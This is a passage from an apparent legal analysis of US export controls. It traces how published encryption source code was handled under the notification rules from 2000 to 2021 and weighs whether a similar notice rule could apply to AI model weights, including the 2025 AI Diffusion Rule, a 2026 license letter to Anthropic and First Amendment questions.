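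BIS also exempted publishers from the visitor checks it required of websites offering certain commercial encryption products. The January rule described public source code as "released from 'EI' controls". BIS explained in October that this meant release only from these checks, not from all encryption controls.

Only the initial export required a notice. Later users of the code did not have to send one, and foreign companies could build products with it without submitting them for review. Programmers could also help foreigners working with the code, which the rules on technical assistance might otherwise have restricted. Without these terms, each new user could have required another filing, and an open-source project cannot keep track of its users.

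### Compiled code and royalties, 2000 to 2011

TSU at first covered only source code, although most users want a program that is ready to run. On October 19, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), a final rule with the same title as the January one, extended the exception to object code compiled from qualifying source code. The object code had to be free apart from reasonable charges for copying and distribution. If the publisher charged more than that, License Exception ENC applied instead.

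In June 2002 BIS removed the distinctions based on payment. Its *Revisions and Clarifications to Encryption Controls in the Export Administration Regulations* (2002) made all public encryption source code eligible for TSU once the publisher had sent the notice, even if the publisher collected royalties on products made with it. Public object code compiled from that source code also qualified. The phone company in the earlier example could now use the same provision as the volunteer programmer.

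However, BIS kept the rule limited to public code. A company that put an open-source encryption library into a closed product still had to follow the rules for commercial products.

The next major change applied only to object code. In *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011), BIS removed public object code from the EAR, provided that the matching source code met the terms of TSU, including the notice. BIS reasoned that it did not restrict anyone from making such software public and that anyone could then download it, so giving up control over it would "have no effect on export control policy".

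The same reasoning applies to source code, since anyone can download that too. Yet BIS stated that it was not decontrolling source code, and it did not explain the difference. One likely reason is that the notification requirement depended on source code staying controlled. BIS could decontrol the compiled program because the government would still learn of the project from the required notice about its source code.

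### When notified source code left the EAR

In September 2016, BIS (2016) deleted section 740.13(e) and moved the notification requirement for source code to section 742.15(b), where it remains. BIS described the requirement as unchanged. The move was part of a long rule that mainly brought the Commerce Control List into line with an agreement among 41 countries.

Until 2016, a note to entry 5D002 stated that encryption source code remained subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) even when public, and License Exception TSU permitted its export. The 2016 rule removed that exception for public encryption source code because section 734.7(b) now placed such code outside the EAR once the government had been notified of it.

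Public object code stopped being subject to the EAR in January 2011, and notified source code in September 2016. BIS later wrote that the matching object code had been eligible for TSU until the 2016 rule, but this appears to be a mistake, because the 2011 rule had explicitly removed that code from the EAR.

After the move, publishers still sent the same notice to the same two recipients, but the conditions attached to TSU no longer applied to the code. In 2015, a programmer who had sent the notice still needed a license to email the source code directly to a colleague in Iran. By 2017, the EAR no longer restricted that email, although the Treasury Department's sanctions, which are separate law, could still apply.

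BIS could still require notification because public encryption source code remains subject to the EAR until the publisher sends the notice.

### A worked example

Suppose that in 2017 a group of volunteers in Oregon writes an encryption library, a set of functions that other programmers can build into their own software. The group posts the source code for free on its website and keeps working on it.

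| What happens | Is an email due? | What follows if nobody sends one |
|---|---|---|
| The group posts the source code | Yes, by the time the code goes online | The code stays subject to the EAR, and posting it is an export that needs a license |
| The group fixes a bug or adds a cipher at the same address | No | Nothing |
| The group moves the code to a new website | Yes | The group has not met the terms that keep the code outside the EAR |
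| A German university copies the code onto its own server | No | Nothing, provided the group sent its first email |
| The group posts compiled versions beside the source code | No, the email about the source code is enough | The compiled versions are outside the EAR only if the group sent the email about the source code |

The first email mattered most because, if the volunteers forgot it, they had exported controlled software without authorization unless some other exception covered them. They could send it late, but the regulations did not provide for backdating it to cover the days already passed.

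Under the version of the rule that BIS printed in the 2011 notice and carried over in 2016, a group that had sent the government the address of its code did not have to email again when the code there changed. A group that had sent a copy of the code had to send a new one each time it changed the "cryptographic functionality", for example by adding a cipher, but not when it made other changes, such as correcting a spelling mistake in the manual. Sending the address was therefore far better for a project that changed its code every week.

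The 2000 and 2002 versions of the rule did not address updates, so Bernstein had only the assurance that the government's lawyer gave in court. The regulations themselves later gave similar protection to publishers who used a fixed web address.

BIS required a new email each time the location changed, because the address in the government's files would no longer lead to the code. This step is the easiest to overlook, since the volunteers may think of moving the website as housekeeping, particularly if a hosting company closes and they have to move quickly. The regulations did not state a separate consequence for failing to send the email. The natural reading is that the code at the new address does not meet the terms of section 742.15(b) until the group sends it.

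The German university does not have to send a notice, because the duty applies to the initial export and notified source code is outside the EAR when the university copies it. It is less clear whether the volunteers must send another notice if they set up the foreign copy themselves, since a second address may not count as a "changed" one. Reporting it is the cautious course. If the volunteers never sent their first email, the university is passing on American software that is still subject to the EAR, and it cannot easily find this out.

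Notification can also affect the compiled versions. Even when a user downloads only the ready-to-run program, its legal status depends on whether somebody reported the source code.

### Cost, compliance and what officials did with the notices

BIS estimated in both 2000 and 2002 that completing a source code notice would take five minutes. That is plausible for someone who already knows the rule, but the estimate left out the time needed to learn it. A volunteer first had to discover that posting a file could be an export, that a cipher library fell under 5D002, and that the ordinary exclusion for published software did not apply to it.

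The paperwork figures also give a rough upper limit on how many notices BIS expected. In the January rule, BIS estimated that one set of encryption filings would take a total of 692 hours a year. That is enough time for about 8,300 five-minute notices, but BIS must have expected far fewer, because the total also covered commercial exporters' semi-annual reports, which it estimated at four hours. These figures are forecasts for a paperwork review and do not show how many notices BIS received.

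BIS (2008) abolished the notices for several less sensitive classes of encryption but kept the one for public source code. It expected these changes, along with cuts to other filings and reviews, to save the public about $14,000 a year and the government about $5,000. BIS put the public's saving at 9 percent of its paperwork burden, which implies a total of roughly $156,000 a year for everyone who filed. Even if the true cost was several times higher, it was small for an industry that sold encryption worldwide.

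In its explanations of these rules, BIS does not say how many publishers complied or how open-source foundations organized the task. The form had separate lines for the person submitting the notice and the person or company exporting the code, so one volunteer could file for all of a foundation's projects. Because BIS did not normally reply, a careful project would have kept a copy of each email as proof that it had sent one.

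The official guidance also contains little about what the government did with the emails. *Encryption Policy Questions and Answers* warned that BIS might "spot-check" notifications for compliance, but its examples were notices about products rather than public source code. Under the 2002 guidance, officials could reply with questions. The most obvious reason to send the NSA a copy is that it could use the internet addresses to find and study new encryption code, but BIS did not say whether the agency did so. The explanations of the rules do not mention a penalty for a missing notice, though such documents would not be expected to include enforcement records.

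In its 2011 rule, BIS gave up control over public object code because anyone could download it, but it continued to require notice of the source code. By the same reasoning, the notice did not keep encryption from anyone abroad. This is indirect evidence that BIS valued the notice because it could give the government an address and the name of someone to call.

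## What the 2021 amendment removed and what it kept

On March 29, 2021, BIS stopped requiring the email for most published encryption source code. Code that uses standard cryptography now stops being subject to the EAR as soon as its author publishes it. Anyone who publishes code that performs non-standard cryptography must still email BIS and the NSA.

BIS made the change in *Export Administration Regulations* (2021), a final rule named after the regulations it amended (86 FR 16482). Most of the rule carried out decisions of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods. To do so, it revised 22 entries on the Commerce Control List, including entries on slaughterhouse shotguns and spacecraft software. BIS presented the end of the email requirement separately, as one of several cuts to its own encryption paperwork.

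### The duty that remains

Section 742.15(b) now has two paragraphs. The first excludes public source code classified under 5D002 from the EAR, subject to the notification duty in the second. In the text in force in April 2026, BIS limits that duty to code that "provides or performs" non-standard cryptography. The publisher must email the code's internet address or a copy of the code to BIS and to the ENC Encryption Request Coordinator, the NSA contact from the original procedure.

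BIS kept the old rules for updates. Publishers who sent a copy of the code must send a new one whenever they change its cryptographic functionality, while those who sent a web address need to report only a change of address.

If the designers of a new cipher keep revising it, a web address is a weaker record for the government than a copy of the code. An official who opens the link a year later may find a different cipher from the one the programmers first posted, and no one will have emailed the government about the change.

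The notification paragraph sets no deadline and does not require the email before the code goes online. Sidley's *BIS Loosens Controls on Less Sensitive, Mass Market Encryption Items* (2021), a law firm's summary, nevertheless describes the remaining duty as prior notice. The safe course is to send the email at the moment of publication, because the code stays subject to the EAR until the publisher sends it. BIS did set an explicit deadline for beta test software with non-standard cryptography, whose exporters must send technical information about the product "by the time of export or reexport".

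The rule still treats public object code the same way as its source code, so object code with standard cryptography no longer requires an email to the government. The Oregon volunteers in the earlier example could now post their library, compile it and move it to a new website without notifying the government, provided they used standard ciphers.

### Which cryptography is non-standard

BIS defines non-standard cryptography in part 772 of the EAR as any implementation that incorporates or uses "proprietary or unpublished cryptographic functionality". This includes algorithms and protocols that no "duly recognized international standards body" has adopted or approved and that "have not otherwise been published". BIS names eight such bodies as examples, including the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the technical standards for the internet.

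Approval by a standards body is therefore not essential. If a cryptographer describes a new cipher in full in a journal, it probably does not count as non-standard, even if no committee ever considers it. The word "proprietary" makes it unclear how the definition treats a cipher that a company both publishes and patents. Such a cipher could count as proprietary because the company owns it, or fall outside the definition because anyone can read it. BIS also words the definition differently in its technical questionnaire for products under review, where it omits the words about other publication.

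The rule is easy to apply to a library that implements a published standard, such as Transport Layer Security (TLS), the IETF standard for encrypting traffic between browsers and websites. Programmers who write a new TLS library can post it without sending a notification email, because the definition of non-standard cryptography depends on whether the cryptographic method is public, not on whether the code is new.

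The rule is harder to apply to a project with its own unpublished cipher. Uploading the source code publishes the cipher, so the duty to notify could seem to disappear as soon as it arises. The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, comes close to this view in its guidance *Non-Standard Cryptography*. It describes non-standard cryptography as rare in open source, because a cipher in a published project "will no longer meet the definition", but it advises anyone who uses such a cipher to consult a lawyer.

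Under the Linux Foundation's reading, the duty would almost never apply, since section 742.15(b)(2) covers only source code that is public. BIS also wrote in 2021 that the duty would remain for "a small percentage" of public software, so it evidently expected some publishers to send notices. "Otherwise" more plausibly refers to publication by some means other than releasing the code itself. On that reading, the project must send the email. Sending it is prudent in any case, because it takes a few minutes and wrongly omitting it could leave the code subject to the EAR and make posting it an unlicensed export.

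Under this reading, the designers of a cipher can avoid the notification email by publishing a full description first, which is an odd result. Bernstein wrote both the Snuffle code and an academic paper about it. Under the current definition, he could have published the paper and posted the code a week later without notifying anyone, because the method would already have been public.

Publishing open code that calls a closed encryption tool can also require an email notification. Goodwin's *Spring Cleaning* (2021), another law firm's summary, gives this as its example of code still covered by the duty. A hypothetical case is a messaging app whose developers publish all their own code, but which passes each message to another company's compiled module to be encrypted with a cipher that company keeps secret.

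The developers' code is not exempt just because it contains no cipher. *Identifying Encryption Items*, an older BIS guidance page, explains that the agency may control an item as encryption even if an external library or a third-party product does the encrypting. The definition of non-standard cryptography also covers the "use" of unpublished methods. Posting the app's code does not reveal the secret cipher, so the developers would need to send an email even under the Linux Foundation's reading.

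The result should be different if the closed module used a published standard, because the definition depends on the method, which would be public even though the code was secret. The developers could not read the module themselves, so they would have to trust the other company's description of it.

### BIS's reasons and the 80 percent estimate

BIS's only stated reason for cutting the notices was to "reduce exporters' regulatory burdens". It added that its encryption changes would do this "while still fulfilling U.S. national security and foreign policy objectives". It did not explain why it could do without most of the notices or why it still wanted the rest. BIS now issues the EAR under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which let it skip public comment, so it did not have to answer questions about its choice before the rule took effect.

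The law firm Goodwin called the change a "subtle but important win for free speech" and considered the old notification requirement constitutionally suspect. BIS did not mention free speech or concede any constitutional problem.

In its explanation of the new section 742.15, BIS estimated that the change would produce "an 80% reduction in notifications regarding publicly available encryption software". It did not publish how many of these emailed notifications it had been receiving each year. The estimate does not measure how much published encryption code uses standard ciphers, or how many publishers obeyed the old rule.

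Some summaries are unclear about what the 80 percent figure covers. Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security Relaxes Several Classification* applies it to email notifications in general, after describing the changes for both published source code and beta test software. Sidley quotes the sentence accurately.

The rule also applies an 80 percent figure to the annual reports that companies file on encryption products they have classified themselves. BIS estimated that 75 percent of those reports dealt entirely with mass-market products, such as phones and apps sold to the general public, and that 80 percent of the products in them used standard cryptography. It multiplied these figures to predict a 60 percent fall in those reports. BIS showed no calculation for the emails about published code. It may have assumed the same share of standard cryptography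 there without saying so.

If the estimate was right, a fifth of the emails would have continued. That is a lot if non-standard cryptography is as rare in open source as the Linux Foundation believes. This may be because the emails BIS received were not typical of published code. Goodwin reports that people often overlooked the old duty, particularly individuals, startups and smaller companies. A single project that sent copies of a frequently changing cipher would also have produced many emails. The estimate can't be checked without a count of the notices before and after 2021.

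### Guidance that BIS has not corrected

BIS's website still describes the email as a general condition. In June 2026, BIS stated on its page about encryption items outside the EAR that public source code is not subject to the regulations "once the email notification per section 742.15(b) is sent". It did not mention that only non-standard cryptography needs the email. The page had the same sentence in July 2024, more than three years after the rule changed.

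Other guidance has the same problem. A flowchart that BIS (2017) prepared before the amendment describes the email as a requirement for public source code generally, and it was still on the BIS website in September 2025. BIS begins its overview of encryption controls with the March 2021 rule but mentions only the changes to License Exception ENC.

The regulation prevails over the guidance, so publishers of standard cryptography can ignore these instructions. Following them does little harm, since it only means sending an unnecessary email. A more serious risk is that a company wanting to use an open-source library finds no record of an email and wrongly concludes that the library is still subject to the EAR. The Linux Foundation reduces this risk for its own projects by posting copies of the notices it has sent.

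### What the narrowing suggests about the value of notice

The rule's text best supports the view that routine notices were not worth the trouble. Each one took its sender very little effort, so officials who gave up most of them to save that effort cannot have valued them much. The officials also believed the government could still meet its national security objectives without the notices.

On the same day, BIS also ended the annual reports for most mass-market encryption products, and Wiley's *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls, Reporting Requirements* describes the whole package as part of a slow and steady loosening of encryption controls. The cut to the notification requirement therefore looks more like part of a general effort to reduce paperwork than a new judgment about published code. By contrast, BIS had given a specific reason for releasing public object code from controls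 in 2011.

Another explanation is that the government kept the notices for methods it could not already inspect. BIS did not say this in 2021, but its earlier rules give the idea some support. *Encryption Export Controls* (2010), which introduced the definition of non-standard cryptography, let companies export less sensitive encryption products without waiting 30 days for a technical review, but kept the wait for products with non-standard cryptography. For those products, BIS asks the company for a written description of the algorithm and its source code, which reviewers would have little reason to request for a cipher they could look up.

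In 2021 BIS applied the same distinction to published code. In 2010, however, it had also kept the 30-day review for components such as cryptographic libraries, including those that used standard ciphers, so unfamiliar methods were not its only concern at the time.

The idea of inspection also fits commercial products better than published code, because a company can keep a product's cipher secret until BIS asks for it. Anyone can read source code on a public website, so an email about it only tells officials that the code exists and where to find it. That is more useful for a new cipher than for another copy of a method they already know. In the messaging app example, the email would lead officials to the code that calls the secret cipher, but they would have to get the cipher itself some other way.

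BIS also gave up information that could have been useful, because a library can implement a sound standard badly and a codebreaking agency would want to know about those mistakes. Officials may have had other ways to find such code, or they may have thought the emails added too little, but BIS did not say which in the rule.

The amendment shows that a regulator can start by requiring notice of every publication and later require it only for unfamiliar methods. BIS could make this change fairly easily because cryptography already had recognized standards bodies and a large published literature, so most programmers can quickly tell whether they have to send an email. A similar rule for AI models would need its own test of what is new. Even in cryptography, the test leaves designers of new ciphers unsure whether publishing their code removes the duty to report it.

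## How export control law treats published model weights

The encryption email had legal force because published encryption code stayed subject to the EAR until the publisher sent the email. As of December 2026, model weights that anyone can download and pass on are outside the EAR, like any other published technology, and the Commerce Control List has no entry for model weights. BIS therefore has no control to lift in exchange for a notice.

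The government has twice used export controls on AI models themselves, rather than the chips that run them, and neither action covered an open-weight model. In January 2025, BIS added model weights to its export control list but excluded published weights. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving foreigners access to two models that ran on the company's own servers.

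### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS announced the AI Diffusion Rule on January 13, 2025, and published it two days later (90 FR 4544). Most of the rule concerned exports of advanced chips, but it also created ECCN 4E091, which put model weights on the Commerce Control List for the first time. According to BIS's press release *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), the entry would at first apply to closed models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication.

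BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) required a license to export these weights to any country. Applications faced a presumption of denial if the recipient was headquartered outside the United States and 18 listed allies. An American developer selling a copy of its weights to a company in India would have faced that presumption, but it could have kept a copy in its own data center there without a license if the building met BIS's security conditions.

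BIS did not control weights that were already public, and it also exempted closed models that were weaker than the best open ones. Under a note to the entry, a model was exempt if it was trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the most advanced published model on widely used benchmarks.

Suppose that matching the best published model takes 3 × 10^26 operations, and that a company then publishes the stronger model D.

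| Model | Training operations | License needed before D's release? | License needed after? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, closed | 0.8 × 10^26 | No, it is below the threshold | No |
| B, closed | 2 × 10^26 | No, matching the best published model takes more | No |
| C, closed | 6 × 10^26 | Yes | No, if matching D takes 8 × 10^26 |
| D, open-weight | 8 × 10^26 | Yes, for any private export | No, its weights are public |

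Publishing D would free a competitor's secret weights from control, even if D's developer were not American, because the definition of "published" does not depend on who publishes. Chinese companies could have loosened US controls on American models this way. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes Chinese developers as the current leaders in open-weight releases and cites Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, as an example.

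BIS's press release describes the test slightly differently, as exempting closed models "less powerful" than the best open ones. The two versions would give different results for an inefficiently trained model. If C had used 6 × 10^26 operations and still scored below the old open model, it would apparently have been exempt under the press release's version but would have needed a license under the note.

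### Why BIS left open weights out

BIS stated the exemption for open weights in its press release without defending it. Part of the explanation is that the EAR ordinarily excludes published technology, so it would not have covered posted weights even if 4E091 had described them. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, gives a practical reason, that nobody can contain the distribution of weights after publication. The allowance for weaker closed models follows from this, because a foreign company that could not buy a closed model could download an equally good open one. BIS reasoned similarly in 2011, when it stopped controlling public encryption object code.

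This does not explain why BIS left developers free to publish in the first place. Before they are uploaded, the weights of an open-weight model are as easy to contain as those of a closed one. BIS evidently meant to protect publication, because its security conditions for data centers ended by stating that they did not "apply to or prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". When BIS announced the rule, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said it would keep controls from stifling innovation, but she was describing the rule as a whole.

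### How 4E091 came off the list

The rule's main requirements would have taken effect on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, under President Donald Trump, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, adds that BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement.

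BIS announced its decision to rescind the rule in May 2025 but did not issue the formal notice until 18 months later, on November 19, 2026. 4E091 stayed in the printed regulations in the meantime. Some accounts date the rescission earlier, including *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), which says Trump rescinded the rule immediately on his return to office.

On that date BIS published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which "formally rescinds" the regulations that implemented the AI Diffusion Rule and adds that the government never enforced them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that BIS removed 4E091. BIS kept a few other provisions, including a license exception for chip manufacturing.

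The new parts of the November rule deal with chips. Exporters now need a license if they know advanced chips are going to a data center that will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. This may affect who can train a powerful model, but BIS added no new controls on the trained weights.

### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

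On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which tells one company that specified exports now need a license. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. This one covered Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's newest and most powerful models. Anthropic kept the weights on servers and let customers send prompts over the internet.

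The department acted after Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Rozenshtein, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks said the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

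The letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. BIS's earlier AI Diffusion Rule had been more lenient and let companies from the listed countries share controlled weights with their permanent foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

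Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, sets out the two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a license for specific exports of any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military intelligence service in certain countries, including China and Russia.

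On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 license requirement for a list of trusted partners and for foreign employees of both those partners and Anthropic. Woodward and Rogoyski report that international users regained access to Fable 5 on July 1, with tighter safeguards.

### Objections to the letter

Section 744.22, the regulation behind the letter, concerns military intelligence in a defined group of countries, but the letter applied to every foreign person, including a hospital in Norway or a Canadian programmer in Ohio. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports of the models' hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide requirement on that basis "without precedent".

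Section 4817(b)(2)(B) also requires the department to consult other agencies and give public notice before it identifies a technology as emerging. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter to Lutnick dated June 18, four House members from both parties asked whether the department had taken those steps before it identified the models as emerging technology and, if not, on what authority it had skipped them.

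The members also asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. If they did, the order kept very little from anyone. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two views of when a government should control a model. On one view, it should act only if the model gives an adversary something new. On the other, a dangerous capability is enough, even if rival models have it too, because a government that waits for proof that the capability is new may act too late. BIS had taken the first view in 4E091, which used the best published model as the baseline. The department published no baseline for its 2026 order.

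The most serious objection is that using a hosted model may not be an export at all. A Fable 5 user typed a question and received an answer, but never saw the weights or the source code. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that this was not a "release" of technology, which the deemed-export rule requires. BIS wrote in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release and that potential access to technology is not one either. Mayer Brown adds that in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on the agency's website, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

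One of the government's two possible answers relies on distillation, in which a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this, so access to a model could in time transfer some of its capabilities. But people can also reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, and the EAR still exclude object code from the deemed-export rule.

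The other answer, which Rozenshtein raises, is that some of a model's replies could be controlled technology. Working instructions for an attack might count as information necessary to use equipment or software that the EAR cover. That might justify controlling particular replies, but the letter named the models and did not identify any such reply or any controlled item it would help someone use. On the public record, the critics have the better argument about access, but a much weaker one about the weights, which Rozenshtein considers "the cleanest fit" for export control.

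### The lawsuit and the bill on remote access

On June 23, 2026, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, challenged the letter in the federal district court in Washington. Stanciuc (2026), in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, describes Legion as an American legal technology company with developers in Canada. Legion built its platform on Fable 5 and says it had a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The company asked the court to cancel the directive and bar the government from enforcing it, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers under ECRA and other statutes.

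One of Legion's arguments relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most US sanctions. That Act bars the President from restricting "informational materials". ECRA has no such limit, so the argument may not help Legion much if the court treats the letter purely as an export control.

The case (No. 1:26-cv-02225) has no reported ruling. The return of Fable 5 probably made it harder for Legion to win, because the government can say that Legion has what it wanted. Bernstein's lawsuit ended for a similar reason in 2003, when Judge Patel found that Bernstein no longer faced a concrete threat of enforcement.

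The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would settle the question of hosted access for the future by amending ECRA so that BIS could regulate foreigners' remote access to items subject to the EAR. The House passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown see the bill as a sign that BIS did not already have this power. BIS also took the more conventional route in its November 2026 rule, which addressed remote access by requiring licenses for the chips.

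The bill would make little difference to open-weight models. People who download weights can run them on their own computers, so there is no remote service for BIS to regulate.

### Could a letter stop an open-weight release?

An is-informed letter could restrict at least private transfers of model weights before they are published. Suppose a company in Texas plans to post a new model's weights on Friday, and on Wednesday BIS sends it a letter like Anthropic's. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) explains that an American item remains subject to end-use and end-user controls even if it is not on the Commerce Control List. The company would therefore need a license to send a copy to a partner in Japan on Thursday, unless it could show that BIS had no valid ground for the letter.

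It is less clear whether the company could still post the weights on Friday. It could argue that the weights stop being subject to the EAR as they become public, so posting them is not an export of a controlled item. The exclusion for manuscripts sent to foreign journals supports this argument, because it protects material that an author intends to publish but hasn't yet. BIS could reply that the company exports the weights during the upload, while they are still private, particularly if the receiving server is abroad. BIS could not rely on the rule that putting a program online counts as an export, since that rule covers only encryption software.

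The company's reading fits the present text better, but it might not want to test that reading. Anthropic obeyed the letter it received within hours, even though the legal basis was doubtful. A letter that BIS could not defend in court might still delay a release for weeks.

Once the weights are public, BIS could not use the same kind of letter, because section 744.22(b) applies only to items subject to the EAR and published weights are not. BIS can also restrict the help Americans give certain foreign users, and it might use that power against a developer who helped a foreign intelligence service install an open-weight model. But a public upload would be hard to treat as help for any particular user. Even a valid order to take the files down would not recover the copies people had already made.

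This protection applies only if the weights are published in the legal sense, which requires that anyone who gets them be free to pass them on. Not every open-weight model meets this test. If a developer lets anyone download a model but forbids them to pass it on, or sends the weights only to approved researchers, the weights are probably still subject to the EAR. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic could have used the exclusion for Fable 5. This seems unlikely, because the public could use the model but could not obtain or copy its weights.

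### What a rule for published weights would need

To copy the encryption arrangement, BIS would have to write three provisions. The first would create a classification for the weights, such as a new version of 4E091, and attach a license requirement to it. The second would add an exception to section 734.7 so that those weights remain subject to the EAR after publication. The third, like section 742.15(b), would remove the weights from the EAR once the developer sends the notice.

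If BIS wrote only the classification, developers could escape it by publishing, as they could under 4E091. If it added the exception but did not let developers publish by giving notice, they would need a license to publish, which is the system that Bernstein and Junger fought. Under a notice rule, developers would still need a license if they failed to send the email.

Section 734.7 has two exceptions that BIS could use as templates, one for encryption software and one for machine-ready firearm files. BIS added the firearm exception in 2020, when the government moved control of many firearms from the State Department to the Commerce Department, much as it had done with encryption in 1996.

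It applies to software and technology for producing a complete firearm or its frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism. One example of a machine-ready format in the regulation is G-code, the instructions that tell a computer-controlled tool where to move and cut.

| | Encryption software | Firearm production files | A notice rule for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stays controlled after publication | Software under 5D002 that has not met the terms for release | Files ready for a machine to use | Weights that a new entry describes |
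| What stays outside the EAR | Printed source code | Written descriptions of how to make the part | Papers about the model and its training |
| How published material can leave the EAR | At once for standard cryptography, or after an email for non-standard cryptography | No notice procedure, so posting can need a license | After an email |

Weights resemble the firearm files more than encryption source code, because a computer can load them directly and a person learns little by reading them. BIS could therefore borrow the idea of a machine-ready file to separate weights from research papers. It could not borrow the rest of the firearm exception, because someone who posts a controlled gun file cannot remove it from control by emailing the government. BIS would have to take that notification mechanism from the encryption rule.

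BIS would also have to decide how to treat weights before release. Because 4E091 classified them as technology, the deemed-export rule applied to them. An open project might then need a license to share a draft model with an Indian student volunteering in Boston, although nobody would need one after publication. In 2025, BIS exempted permanent employees of companies from listed countries, but not students or volunteers. A notice rule would need a broader exemption, because otherwise the heaviest burden on developers would come before release, when they had nothing to report.

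The note about the best published model could become useful again if BIS kept it. Weights would then fall under the new entry only if training them took at least as many operations as it would take to match the strongest existing open model. BIS would receive notices about releases that could advance the open frontier, but not about the thousands of smaller ones.

### Whether BIS could act without Congress

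BIS could probably write these provisions under ECRA as it stands. The exclusion for published material is in BIS's own regulations, and BIS has narrowed it for firearm files since Congress passed the statute in 2018. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), an unrelated BIS rule from November, lists the powers the agency relies on. Section 4812 authorizes it to regulate exports of items under US jurisdiction, and section 4813 lets it take any other action necessary to carry out the act, unless the law prohibits that action. BIS also cites section 4821(a) as allowing it to make such changes without first asking for public comment.

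BIS also commonly requires notice as a condition in its rules. The AI Diffusion Rule, for example, let exporters ship modest quantities of chips without applying for a license, but they had to email BIS before the larger of these shipments. The main administrative step in adopting a notice requirement for model weights would be getting approval from the White House budget office, because under the Paperwork Reduction Act nobody has to answer a federal request for information that lacks a valid control number from that office.

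Cremean expects courts to defer to the government on export decisions, and notes that Congress wrote ECRA broadly with emerging technology in mind. But no court has decided whether model weights are "technology" under the act. ECRA defines the term as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and Mayer Brown points out that the department never said which item Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were necessary for. BIS would need to identify that item in a general rule. It could say the item is the model, since a computer needs the weights to run it, but then the weights are as much a part of the item as information about it.

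If BIS treated open weights as an emerging technology under section 4817, it would have to consider whether foreign countries are developing the same technology, how a control would affect development in the United States, and whether the control would limit the technology's spread abroad. Cremean argues that most controls on AI software do badly on these tests. A notice rule would do little harm to American developers but would not limit the technology's spread, so BIS could more easily adopt one under its general powers in sections 4812 and 4813.

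BIS could begin with a temporary classification. Mayer Brown suggests using the holding category 0Y521 to publish technical thresholds for models that concern the government, which would at least give every developer the same rule instead of a private letter. BIS would still have to amend section 734.7 before that classification could apply to published weights.

None of this would protect a rule from a First Amendment challenge, and the administration has shown no interest in writing such a rule. BIS deleted its only entry for weights in November 2026, and according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, the White House's voluntary review framework for new models leaves out open-weight models.

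## Whether the First Amendment protects publishing model weights

If BIS wrote a notice rule for published weights, a developer could challenge it as a restriction on speech. No court appears to have decided whether model weights are speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point out that the Supreme Court has also not ruled on whether software or the text that language models produce is speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, published on the legal site Lawfare on October 28, 2026, Vagle considers it still unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections.

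Much of the debate took place on Lawfare in 2024, around the time the Commerce Department asked for comments on open-weight models. The main question was whether publishing weights is more like publishing a text or handing out a machine.

### The argument that weights only instruct machines

In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (April 4, 2024), Rozenshtein argues against protection. He says courts protected source code because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another, whereas weights mainly serve to make a computer perform inference, which means computing an output from an input. He printed a short program for a toy model beside a list of the model's weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the program, but even an expert cannot tell what the weights mean, and in a real model the list fills many gigabytes. Rozenshtein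 therefore compares weights to object code.

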